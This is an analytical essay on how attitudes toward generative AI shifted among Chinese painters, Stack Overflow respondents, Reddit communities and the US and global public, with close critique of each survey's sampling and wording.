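The painters were unenthusiastic about the tools at first, became slightly less favorable in the year of the big commercial releases, and then warmed by more than six points. This is the opposite of the usual story, in which artists welcome the tools and then turn on them.

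The interviews give the usual story some limited support. In 2021 several painters had tried free apps or demo websites for fun, and one described AI as "like a toy". By 2022 they were complaining that AI pictures were everywhere and calling them garbage and soulless. But they had been only mildly curious before. Only one of the 17 reported using AI in creative work in 2021, so the panel includes almost no early adopters and cannot show whether they changed their minds.

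Most of the warming must have come from people who changed their ratings, not from sceptics dropping out. The 17 ratings in 2021 add up to 37, so even if the four people who later left had all given zero, the other 13 would have averaged only 2.85 that year. If all four had stayed and given zero in 2025, the average for the whole group would still have been about 5.8.

The painters gave mixed reasons. Some thought the pictures had become good. One saved AI-generated comic characters for their colours, and Meng and colleagues counted words such as "ugly" and "trash" 155 times in the 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and hardly at all in 2024. So some painters may have kept the same standards while the pictures improved to meet them. Others gave in to pressure. A painter whose colleagues were already using AI said in 2024, "I have no choice". By 2025 five participants reported lower pay, fewer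 openings or unemployment, and one was making three concept drawings a day instead of one a week for nearly the same salary. The average rating that year was still 7.57. A high rating seems to mean that painters found AI useful at work, but they could still resent what it had done to the job.

Agreement that copyright needs clarifying rose until 2024 and then stayed at 9.57. The statement was about the copyright and authorship of "AI-generated works", so a painter who uses AI every day and wants to own the results would agree with it too. The rise is therefore not clear evidence of growing opposition to training on artists' work, though some painters did fear such training.

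Hobbyists stayed warier than professionals. By 2025 professionals averaged close to 8 on the overall rating and hobbyists around 6, and hobbyists worried more about shrinking demand (nearly 4, against about 2.5). The researchers call this comparison indicative, since it covers only the five professionals and three hobbyists who gave complete answers and whose status had not changed. They attribute the gap to professionals having clients and employers who expected AI, while hobbyists could go on ignoring it.

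Caution is also warranted because everyone in the panel lived in China, had volunteered for a five-year study of AI, and may have meant something different by "generative AI" in 2025 than in 2021. Someone probably miscounted the dropouts, too. Thirteen whole-number answers cannot average 7.57, because a total of 98 gives 7.54 and 99 gives 7.62, but 14 answers totalling 106 can. The paper also quotes one painter in 2025 whom it lists as having left after 2022. A miscount wouldn't undo a rise of this size, but it makes the decimals unreliable.

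### Stack Overflow's falling approval

Programmers offer a much larger sample. Stack Overflow surveys them every year, and in 2023 it began asking how they felt about using AI tools in their work. Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reported that 77 per cent were favourable. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reported that this share then fell to 72 per cent and later to 60, while the share using the tools rose from 44 per cent to 62 and then 79.

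| Survey | Favourable | Unfavourable | Using AI tools | Answers to the opinion question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | – | 44% | – |
| 2024 | 72% | 6% | 62% | 45,873 |
| 2025 | 60% | 20% | 79% | 33,412 |
| 2026 | 62% | 22% | Question changed | 14,428 |

"Favourable" combines the two most positive answers, as Stack Overflow analyst Erin Yepis explained in VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers* (2024). The falls may reflect people trying the tools and being disappointed, as the company suggested about the first one. Yepis told LeadDev (2025) that the second had "likely a few forces" behind it.

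One cause was probably a change in who answered. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, 60,907 people answered the question about using AI, and about 46,000 of them used it or planned to. The question about their opinion of AI had 45,873 answers, so it looks very much as if only those people were asked it. In the *Developer Survey 2025*, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,412 the one about opinion, so nearly everyone answered both, including the 16 per cent who had no plans to use AI.

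How much could this matter? About 19,950 people gave a favourable answer in 2025, and about 5,450 respondents had no plans to use AI. If none of those 5,450 were favourable, approval among everyone else was

19,950 ÷ (33,412 − 5,450) = 71 per cent

That is almost the same as the year before. If a fifth of them were favourable, the figure was 67 per cent, a fall of five points instead of twelve. Alternatively, adding the people with no plans to the 2024 figure, again assuming that none were favourable, gives 54 per cent, so approval among all respondents would have risen to 60 per cent in 2025.

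The jump in unfavourable answers from 6 to 20 per cent is also easier to understand if the survey had just begun counting people who had decided against AI. Trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43 to 33 per cent, but this comparison appears to have the same flaw. Only current users seem to have answered in 2024, and the 2025 figure could be as high as 42 per cent among users.

The earlier fall, from 77 to 72 per cent, is harder to dismiss. The 2023 write-up gave trust figures only for people using or planning to use AI, so the opinion question may well have gone only to them too. That group grew from 70 to 76 per cent of respondents. If everyone already in it had kept the same views, only about one in ten of the newcomers could have been favourable, which is hard to believe of people who were using the tools or planned to. Either some users came to like AI less, or the survey reached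 a different set of programmers.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 62 per cent approval, so the fall has at least stopped. Approval is 71 per cent among people who use AI daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But the new form changed "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", and the share choosing "very favorable" rose from 23 to 32 per cent, perhaps partly because moderately pleased people disliked the milder wording.

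The trust question shows how much a survey's wording can affect its results. Stack Overflow announced that 87 per cent now had some trust in AI's output, far more than the year before. But the largest group, 48 per cent, chose a new answer, that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. A careful programmer could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

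It is also unclear whether many non-users answered in 2026. Only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". If non-users were that rare, the 2026 figure should be compared with the 72 per cent of 2024, which means users' approval fell by ten points in two years. If non-users mostly chose "I do not trust it for most work tasks", the right comparison is with 2025, and little has changed. Stack Overflow publishes respondents' individual answers without their names, so recalculating the figures for users alone could probably settle the 2025 question, and perhaps this one.

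### What a survey like this can show

Stack Overflow's survey uses a new, self-selected sample each time instead of following the same people. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it.

The large numbers don't settle this, because respondents chose to take part. If the 33,412 people who gave an opinion in 2025 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for who chose to respond. About 65,000 people responded in 2024, 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Some of the missing programmers probably now ask a chatbot and rarely visit the site, which would leave a more sceptical group of respondents. Others may have left in anger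 over the company's deals with AI firms, which would leave a group friendlier to AI. The totals don't show which group of missing programmers was larger.

Such a survey can compare people within a single year quite well. In 2026, daily users were more favourable than respondents as a whole. In 2025, professionals (61 per cent) were more favourable than people learning to code (53 per cent). This is consistent with the gap between professional and hobbyist painters, although learners were also more likely to have no plans to use AI. These comparisons cannot show whether using the tools makes people like them or whether people who like them use them more.

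Stack Overflow's survey also began asking about AI too late to record what early adopters first thought. Its first questions came two years after GitHub's Copilot preview opened, when ChatGPT was already out. A programmer who loved the preview and hated the paid product would appear in the 2023 figures only as someone with an unfavourable view. Surveys of game developers that began at a similar time have the same gap. National polls can avoid self-selection by sampling at random, but they rarely report how the same people's views changed.

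### Text tools and image tools

The painters were mostly judging pictures and the programmers were judging code, so their scores don't really measure the same attitude to AI. Many artists themselves distinguish between kinds of AI output. In *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied artists who draw original characters, invented figures whose looks and life stories they may develop for years. Many of these artists' communities, including a Reddit group for original characters, forbid AI-generated pictures, but the artists still consider text tools "neutral and acceptable".

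Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that plays an artist's character. The artist supplies the character's profile, and the program, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, replies in character and displays what the character notices, thinks of the other speaker and does. It doesn't draw pictures. Fourteen artists tried it, and seven went on to make new pictures of their characters without being asked. These were volunteers testing a tool built to suit them, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about artists in general. The forum rules are better evidence, since nobody wrote them to please a researcher. But they only ban AI in one medium and tolerate it in another, and don't measure how much anyone likes it in either.

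The split makes sense if artists object mainly to software that does the part of their work they care about. A chatbot that invents a character's childhood leaves the drawing to the artist, while an image generator takes it over. Novelists might well object more to the chatbot.

An average survey rating can change even if the same people answer and none of them changes their mind. For example, an illustrator might rate image generators 2 out of 10 and chatbots 7. Asked about "generative AI" in September 2022, the illustrator would probably think of Midjourney and answer 2. Two years later, ChatGPT might come to mind first, and the answer could be 7.

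## How did online communities divide into supporters and opponents?

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but Reddit users choose whether and where to discuss AI. Two large studies of Reddit posts had different results, and both can be right because the researchers collected posts from mostly different forums. In one study, most people were asking how to get the software to work. In the other, nearly a third of the posts in some forums were rude or insulting.

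### What people in creative forums talked about

Liu and colleagues collected 122,506 posts and about 1.55 million comments from 80 subreddits through Reddit's programme for researchers. The subreddits ranged from r/watercolor and r/painting to r/midjourney and r/ChatGPT, and the researchers kept only text that contained a word from a long list of AI terms. They read 900 conversations, identified eight themes, and had a language model sort the rest. When tested on conversations they had sorted by hand, the model chose the same theme 81 per cent of the time.

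Between April 2022 and February 2025, about 55 to 60 per cent of the conversations were about practical matters, such as how to connect two programs or why a model trained on photographs of two friends kept blending their faces. Ethics, which included jobs, copyright, bias, privacy and misuse, usually took up about 4 to 7 per cent.

Conversations about ethics increased around particular events. Liu and colleagues counted 13 in April 2022 and 70 in October. In December, after the release of ChatGPT and a craze for paid AI portraits from the app Lensa, there were 276. The largest monthly count they give is 411, for April 2023. By June the count had dropped to 196, but Reddit users were protesting against the site's new charges for outside apps at the time, and practical conversations also fell, by a third. The count was back up to 295 in December 2024.

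Creative people's conversations about the ethics of AI rose from 13 in April 2022 to 276 in December, but their share of all AI conversations fell from roughly 18 per cent to 8 per cent. The shares that Liu and colleagues give imply a total of only about 72 AI conversations in April. So few conversations can't prove much, but they give no sign that these forums were free of ethical worries before the commercial launches.

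Conversations about ethics are also not always complaints about AI. Of the 93 the researchers sorted by hand, 36 were about the effects on work, art and education, and only 8 were about copyright. Another 17 were about misuse and safety, some from people annoyed that safety measures had made the tools worse. One person wanted help answering the charge that AI "steals" artists' jobs.

The arguments seem to have happened mostly in the replies. Liu and colleagues used a program that groups texts by the words they share. In the comments, it found separate topics for copyright and artists' rights (9.1 per cent of comments) and for the AI industry and its effects on jobs (8.7 per cent). It found no separate copyright topic in the posts. Someone who asks for help with a prompt may therefore get both an answer and an argument in the same thread, which the study counts as one practical conversation.

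The data could also miss opposition because of forum rules. Many creative subreddits had banned AI pictures by 2024, and *AI Rules?* (2024) describes a general trend of opposition in their rules. A forum that deletes AI posts will have few conversations about AI in the data, however strongly its members feel. Even so, practical talk was the largest theme in the general art forums too, at 43 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent in the forums for particular tools.

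### Forums for the quarrel itself

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 15 June 2026. Four were large forums for general talk about AI, such as r/ChatGPT. In the other 21, people mainly opposed AI, supported it or argued about it. They included a forum in this second group if its name or description stated such a purpose or, where that was unclear, if at least 11 of 20 sampled posts were about the dispute over AI.

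A language model then used the title and text of each usable post to classify it as toxic or not, with toxic meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to drive people out of a discussion. It also identified the main target of each toxic post. Strong criticism of AI or an AI company counted as toxic only if it turned into insult.

| Type of forum | Forums | Posts judged | Toxic | Most common target of toxic posts |
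|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 4 | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 15 | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 2 | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All conflict forums | 21 | 64,776 | 30.0% | – |
| General AI | 4 | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Multiplying the rates gives the share of all posts that insulted the other side, which was about 24 per cent in the pro-AI forums and about 14 per cent in the anti-AI forums.

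The figures don't really show that AI's supporters are more toxic than its opponents. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94 per cent of the pro-AI posts, and 37 per cent of its posts were toxic. In the other three pro-AI forums together, the rate was about 10 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues treated each forum as a single observation, the differences between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed forums were small enough that they could be due to chance.

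The anti-AI forums also vary a lot in their targets. In the three largest, r/antiai, r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art, supporters of AI received about half of the abuse. In r/clankers, whose name is a mocking word for robots and AI systems, 84 per cent of the toxic posts attacked AI itself.

The gap between 30.0 and 4.4 per cent is much too large to come from the model's mistakes. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and the model missed 24 of the 112 they considered toxic and wrongly flagged 32 others. In the conflict forums the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

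Part of the gap may come from moderation, though. Zhang and colleagues had to drop posts that a moderator or the author had already removed, which made up 31 per cent of posts in the general forums and only 8 per cent in the conflict forums. If many of the missing posts were rude, the general forums were less polite than they look. The researchers also dropped posts without text, which were about half of all posts in the conflict forums. Many of those were probably pictures and memes, and nobody knows how hostile they were.

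People also go to a conflict forum to argue, or at least to complain with others, so the 30 per cent figure is weak evidence of how artists or programmers talk about AI elsewhere.

### More people, but about the same temper

The number of usable posts in the conflict forums rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, a 38-fold increase. The share that were toxic rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024, then stayed between about 27 and 35 per cent every month.

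In March 2025, OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Posts in the conflict forums rose by 141 per cent that month, compared with 43 per cent in the general forums, but their toxicity hardly changed. The first post in r/antiai dates from the same month. Over the next 15 months the forum received 47,035 posts, more than any other conflict forum.

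As a forum grows, the number of toxic posts rises even if their rate stays steady. At these rates, there were about 30 toxic posts in January 2023 and about 1,400 in January 2026. Someone who remembers the dispute getting much uglier may have seen more toxic posts rather than a higher proportion of them.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report where people had posted before they joined, so the growth can't show how many of them were early fans who had changed their minds. Some may have been artists who had been complaining elsewhere for years. r/ArtistHate appears in both studies, so some of the anger that Liu and colleagues counted as part of creative Reddit also belongs to the conflict that Zhang and colleagues studied. Most people didn't stay long, with 73 per cent of the 175,246 authors across all 25 forums posting only once.

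### How both studies can be right

Liu and colleagues measured what people talked about, while Zhang and colleagues measured how people treated each other. The two studies also cover different periods. Liu's data end in February 2025, the month before r/antiai appeared, so they don't include the forum that produced more than a quarter of all the conflict posts.

Most people who write about AI on Reddit seem to do it in forums where insults are fairly rare and the usual subject is how to get something done. A much smaller group, which has grown quickly, gathers in forums for or against AI. The 21 conflict forums had 166,045 posts in total, before any were dropped, while r/ChatGPT alone had 412,950. Zhang and colleagues kept only the four busiest general forums, leaving out others such as r/StableDiffusion and r/midjourney, where many people discuss the tools.

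Many others probably ignore AI. They are hard to count because they don't post about it, and both studies began with forums or posts that discussed it.

In the general AI forums, people who lost their temper mostly insulted software and companies, whereas in the pro-AI forums and the largest anti-AI forums they mostly insulted each other. This fits affective polarisation among a committed minority quite well, but it isn't evidence that opinion across Reddit split into two halves. The figures could be the same if most Reddit users were indifferent and a few thousand cared enough to start rival forums.

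### How supporters see themselves

QOSHE's *Inside the heated subreddit where AI-generated art is celebrated over ‘pencil slop’* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, describes two sister forums where supporters gather. The supporters call themselves "pros" and their critics "antis". People go to r/DefendingAIArt more to speak freely in favour of AI than to show their pictures. One of its pinned posts lists court cases in which judges dismissed copyright claims about AI. Another argues that training a model on an artist's work is like looking at finished work and learning from it, which people do all day for free.

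Much of the rest is about critics of AI. The most popular posts include stories of tricking critics into condemning a human-made picture, examples of their supposed hypocrisy, and jokes about not caring where a picture came from. Supporters in this forum see themselves as people ridiculed for a harmless hobby.

Some hobbyists who make AI pictures dislike the AI business too. Hyperallergic's *Inside the Magical World of AI Prompters on Reddit* follows users of QR Monster, a tool that hides one image inside another, such as a restaurant's scannable menu code inside a picture of a pizza. A user named Ugleh used it to hide a spiral in the streets of a medieval town. A week after Ugleh's pictures went viral, Pintjaguar hid the logos of Nike, Bayer and Exxon inside scenes of deforestation and sweatshops. Hyperallergic saw this as part of a pattern of AI artists turning against "anything that smells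 of business".

These people are a lot like the early adopters who played with CLIP notebooks in 2021. They share their methods, like strange results, and don't care much for the companies. Commercialisation evidently didn't turn everyone with that outlook into an opponent, and some went on enjoying the tools while mocking the businesses that wanted to use them.

Coffin (2026), in *Anti-AI’s Cultural Moment Is Over*, offers a more political argument that AI makes it harder for corporations to control how people make and distribute things, and that total rejection of AI has wrongly passed for a defence of workers and artists. He also thinks some of the loudest critics have become so hostile that it is difficult to believe they care about humanity. That criticism is about their behaviour and doesn't depend on whether they are right about AI.

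### How opponents see themselves

Opponents also describe themselves as defending people against corporations. According to QOSHE, they usually argue that AI pictures lack the soul of human work, that companies built the generators by taking artists' work without permission, and that the results take opportunities from working artists. The names of anti-AI forums suggest a wider range of grievances. Besides r/Ai_art_is_not_art, there are r/FacebookAIslop, which is about junk in people's feeds, and r/AIDangers.

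Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 posts in the conflict forums that proposed, shared or seriously discussed practical action against AI. More than half of these actions targeted the collection of training data. The most common method was to run a picture through software that alters it slightly, so that a model has trouble learning from it. Only a small share of the actions involved deliberately feeding false material to AI companies.

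People who discuss these measures are less likely to have posted something toxic than equally active authors in the same forum. Zhang and colleagues found that their odds were about 30 per cent lower after adjusting for forum and how often people post. Without those adjustments, 27 per cent of them had written something toxic, compared with 11 per cent of all authors, because they post much more often and belong to angrier forums.

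The two camps have a little common ground. Of the 14 posts in pro-AI forums that criticised picture-protecting software, 6 expressed doubt that it worked and 5 mocked its users. None objected in principle to artists protecting their pictures, and two said outright that artists were free to do so. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the camps disagree less about whether artists may refuse the use of their work than about whether others need their permission to use it.

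### What keeps the camps apart

Supporters have two forums, r/DefendingAIArt, which forbids debate, and r/aiwars, where people go to argue. QOSHE reported that the comments in r/DefendingAIArt were entirely free of argument. The ban on debate makes sense for people tired of ridicule, but it also means that regular readers rarely meet polite critics there and instead read other members' reports of badly behaved ones. Of the 12 r/DefendingAIArt posts in the conflict study that dealt with harassment or pressure between the camps, 7 documented harassment by the other side.

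Moderators also ban people for belonging to the other side's forums. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI forum announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 someone in a pro-AI forum asked why it didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. These are only two posts, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how common such bans are. But moderators who use bots this way are deliberately creating a composition effect, since someone who joins the other side's forum out of curiosity can be banned from their own.

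Both camps also use Reddit's own systems against each other. Supporters have proposed reporting opponents to the site's administrators and coordinating their votes. Opponents have described reporting AI pictures as spam and reposting AI videos elsewhere to trigger automatic copyright checks. Zhang and colleagues found only ten posts that described concrete steps like these, five from each side, so most members probably don't take them. Still, a supporter whose pictures are removed after a false spam report will reasonably blame the other camp.

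Opponents also call promoters of AI "AI bros" and people attached to chatbots "cogsuckers", while supporters call opponents "luddites". Some supporters have answered "slop" with "pencil slop", meaning pictures drawn by hand. Names like "AI bro" describe a type of person, so someone can't get rid of the label by making a better argument.

Mixed forums such as r/aiwars, where both sides post, offer a rough test of whether more contact would reduce hostility. About a quarter of posts in these forums were toxic, a slightly smaller share than in the one-sided forums, but the difference could be chance. The two sides insulted each other about equally. People who choose to post in a forum for arguing about AI are not typical, though, so this doesn't show that ordinary artists and users of image generators would treat each other the same way.

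### Pressure on everyone else

Forums about other subjects have also been drawn into the dispute over AI. 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop* describes how members of r/twinpeaks, a forum for fans of the television series, protested when its moderators allowed AI art. They filled the forum with AI pictures of the show's hero, Dale Cooper, and scripts written by ChatGPT. After about two days the moderators reversed the decision and deleted the posts.

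Programmers had a similar fight in October 2026, when the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, pointed out that the accompanying rules also shut out people who maintain a project alone and people who don't speak English. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, the rules set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience. After a backlash the moderators promised to review the rules, but they had not resolved the matter by 27 October. Popular AI is a newsletter for people who run AI on their own computers, so it was unlikely to welcome the ban, but it objected mostly that the rules affected developers regardless of their views on AI.

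A site can try to keep both groups. Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, requires people to label each picture as human-made or AI-generated (*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, 2024). This works only if people label their pictures honestly and everyone else believes them.

In late December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, then a forum of 22 million members, removed a digital painting by Ben Moran called "a muse in warzone" and banned the artist for breaking the rule against AI art. In Vice's *I Don't Believe You*, Moran says that no AI was involved and that an offer to show how the picture was made did not change the moderator's mind. The case went viral, and r/Art went into lockdown while people argued about it.

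The accusations have continued. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook calling his comics and illustrations AI-generated, or asking whether they were. He draws everything by hand and publishes time-lapse recordings of his process, but he finds that the comments are getting stronger. Revoy has more than 20 years of pictures online and objects to companies training models on them without his consent, so he often shares his accusers' complaint.

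## Is the wider public divided, or mostly negative?

In the United States, polls of random samples consistently show far more people worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. These polls include people who never post about AI, while forums for or against it attract people who care enough to join one.

Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one of them, the non-partisan Pew Research Center asked adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were mainly excited, a ratio of more than five to one. When Pew first asked the question in November 2021, the ratio was about two to one.

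The general public never shared the enthusiasm of the people who played AI Dungeon or experimented with CLIP notebooks. It was already wary in 2021 and became warier afterward.

People may also have had a different technology in mind in 2021, when Pew's question defined AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked people in February 2026 which technology they thought of first when they thought of AI. About three in ten adults named chatbots, the most common answer, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

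### How the question changes the answer

All five surveys chose people at random. Quinnipiac University rang randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used panels recruited mostly by writing to random addresses. Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3 per cent agreed. Stack Overflow's yearly survey of programmers is also open to anyone, so its approval figures are not really comparable with those from the five surveys.

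Question wording affects poll results even when the sample is random. The table adds two polls to Roser's comparison, one by Gottfried and colleagues and one from the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The June figures from the University of Pennsylvania are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | What it asked about | Negative | Positive | Neither |
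|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 (Roser) | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Pew, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 (Roser) | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Society better or worse in 20 years | 54% | 37% | 9% |

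The first three polls let people answer that the good and the bad were equal, and about a third of respondents did. NORC's only middle answer was "not much difference", which few people chose. The "equal" answer seems to draw more people from the positive side than from the negative. Positive answers are between 9 and 18 per cent in the first three polls and above 30 per cent in the other two, while negative answers differ much less. Evidently, many people will say that AI does more good than harm if they have to choose, but would rather say the two are equal.

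The five-to-one ratio is therefore partly due to Pew's question. "Excited" is also a strong word, and someone who expects AI to be fairly useful may not feel excited about it. The change since 2021 is better evidence because Pew kept the same possible answers.

Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In an Ipsos survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

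### Polarisation would look different

If the public had polarised on AI, the concerned and excited groups would both have grown while the middle shrank. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the figures for every year. Most of the party figures come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The 2021 party estimate comes from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts Republicans about 15 points above Democrats that year.

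| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| All adults: equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| All adults: more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Democrats: more concerned | 31% | – | 46% | – | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans: more concerned | about 46% | – | 59% | – | 50% | 49% |
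| Ages 18–29: more concerned | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64: more concerned | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

The middle did shrink, by eight points, but the excited group halved. Opinion moved in one direction.

Almost all of the change in opinion came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and its competitors spread. This fits the idea that the commercial releases caused it. The national figures have barely moved since, so factors that kept growing after 2023 can't explain them without further argument.

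### Republicans and Democrats changed places

Concern rose by roughly the same amount in both parties until 2023. Over the next three years, it fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats, so the national average held steady. Republicans were 13 points more worried than Democrats in 2023, the parties were level in 2025, and Democrats were seven points more worried in 2026.

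One likely reason is the change of president in January 2025. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share among Democrats rose by 20 points over the same period, to 74 per cent. In March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54 per cent) than trusted their own country (36 per cent). Some people who say they are worried about AI may really be worried about who is in charge of it.

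This can't be the whole explanation, because concern among Democrats rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president.

The parties differ more on other questions. In September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). This was a majority of both parties, despite the 22-point gap. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

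Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the same poll, 23 per cent of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could do a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that another poll that month, by *The New York Times* and Siena, found a small Republican edge among voters.

These polls asked people about AI and politicians, but not what they thought of neighbours who disagreed with them, so the polls can't show whether the mutual dislike in the Reddit forums has spread to the wider public.

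### The young lost the most enthusiasm

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group and the most excited. That year, 25 per cent of them were more excited than concerned. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11 per cent, and 55 per cent were more concerned than excited. People aged 50 to 64 became 12 points less worried after 2023, so the steady average also conceals opposite trends by age. Figures for a single age group come from fewer people and can shift by a few points by chance, but concern among the young rose by far more than that.

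Of all the national figures, this one comes closest to the story of a community that welcomed AI and then turned against it. But the people under 30 in 2026 are not quite the same people as in 2021. Roughly two-fifths of them were too young for the first survey, and those who were in their late twenties then have since left the group. Suppose that the others had never changed their minds and that 31 per cent of them were still concerned. For the whole group to reach 55 per cent, the share *x* of newcomers who are concerned would have to satisfy

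0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × *x* = 55

which gives *x* = 91 per cent. Hardly any group in these polls is that united, so a good many young adults must have changed their minds.

Among adults under 50, 57 per cent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. Yet 48 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

### One small enthusiastic group

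About one in ten Americans are very keen on AI. The share was 9 per cent in Pew's survey. In Gallup's, 9 per cent chose the positive answer, and in Annenberg's, 8 per cent expected AI to have a "very positive" effect on the country.

Most of the adults who were very positive use AI a lot. Annenberg classed 34 per cent of adults as heavy users, meaning they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. Of these heavy users, 16 per cent were very positive. They make up 5.4 per cent of all adults (0.34 × 16), or about two-thirds of everyone who was very positive.

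Heavy users are also the only group that looks evenly divided, with 29 per cent expecting a good effect and 29 per cent a bad one. Their most common answer, though, was that the good and bad effects would be equal. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected harm and 9 per cent expected good.

AI experts are even more optimistic. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly report on AI, reports that 69 per cent of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 21 per cent of the American public. For medical care, the figures are 84 and 44 per cent.

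Public opinion is better described as a general decline that left one small enthusiastic group than as a split between two opposing camps. Many other people are mildly optimistic, and they give most of the positive answers when a poll has no "equal" option. But most of them choose the middle option when there is one, so they are unlikely to join a forum to defend AI art.

### Other countries are more hopeful

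American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, September 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. In 25, most people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries.

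A Pew survey published five days earlier, also of 37 countries, had the gloomier headline *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Both surveys can be right, since people who like what AI does for them may still expect it to eliminate jobs. Both found concern especially widespread in richer countries.

Other countries look less positive about AI on Pew's usual question about concern and excitement than on Gallup's question. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, where a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited and 42 per cent were equally both. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Only 16 per cent were in South Korea, which is also a wealthy country, so wealth alone doesn't explain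 the concern. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited.

Hope and worry can also rise together. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks grew from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52 per cent. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points and excitement by two.

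The same report describes opinion in China as very optimistic. The Chinese painters whom Meng and colleagues followed may have warmed to AI partly because the people around them liked it. American illustrators who warmed to AI would have been disagreeing with most people around them.

### More users, but no more approval

More Americans are using AI, but they remain negative about it. The share who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The real increase may be larger, because the earlier question, "Have you ever used" a chatbot, would have counted someone who tried ChatGPT once, while the later one asked whether people "ever use" one. In the 2026 survey, only 16 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40 per cent expected a bad one.

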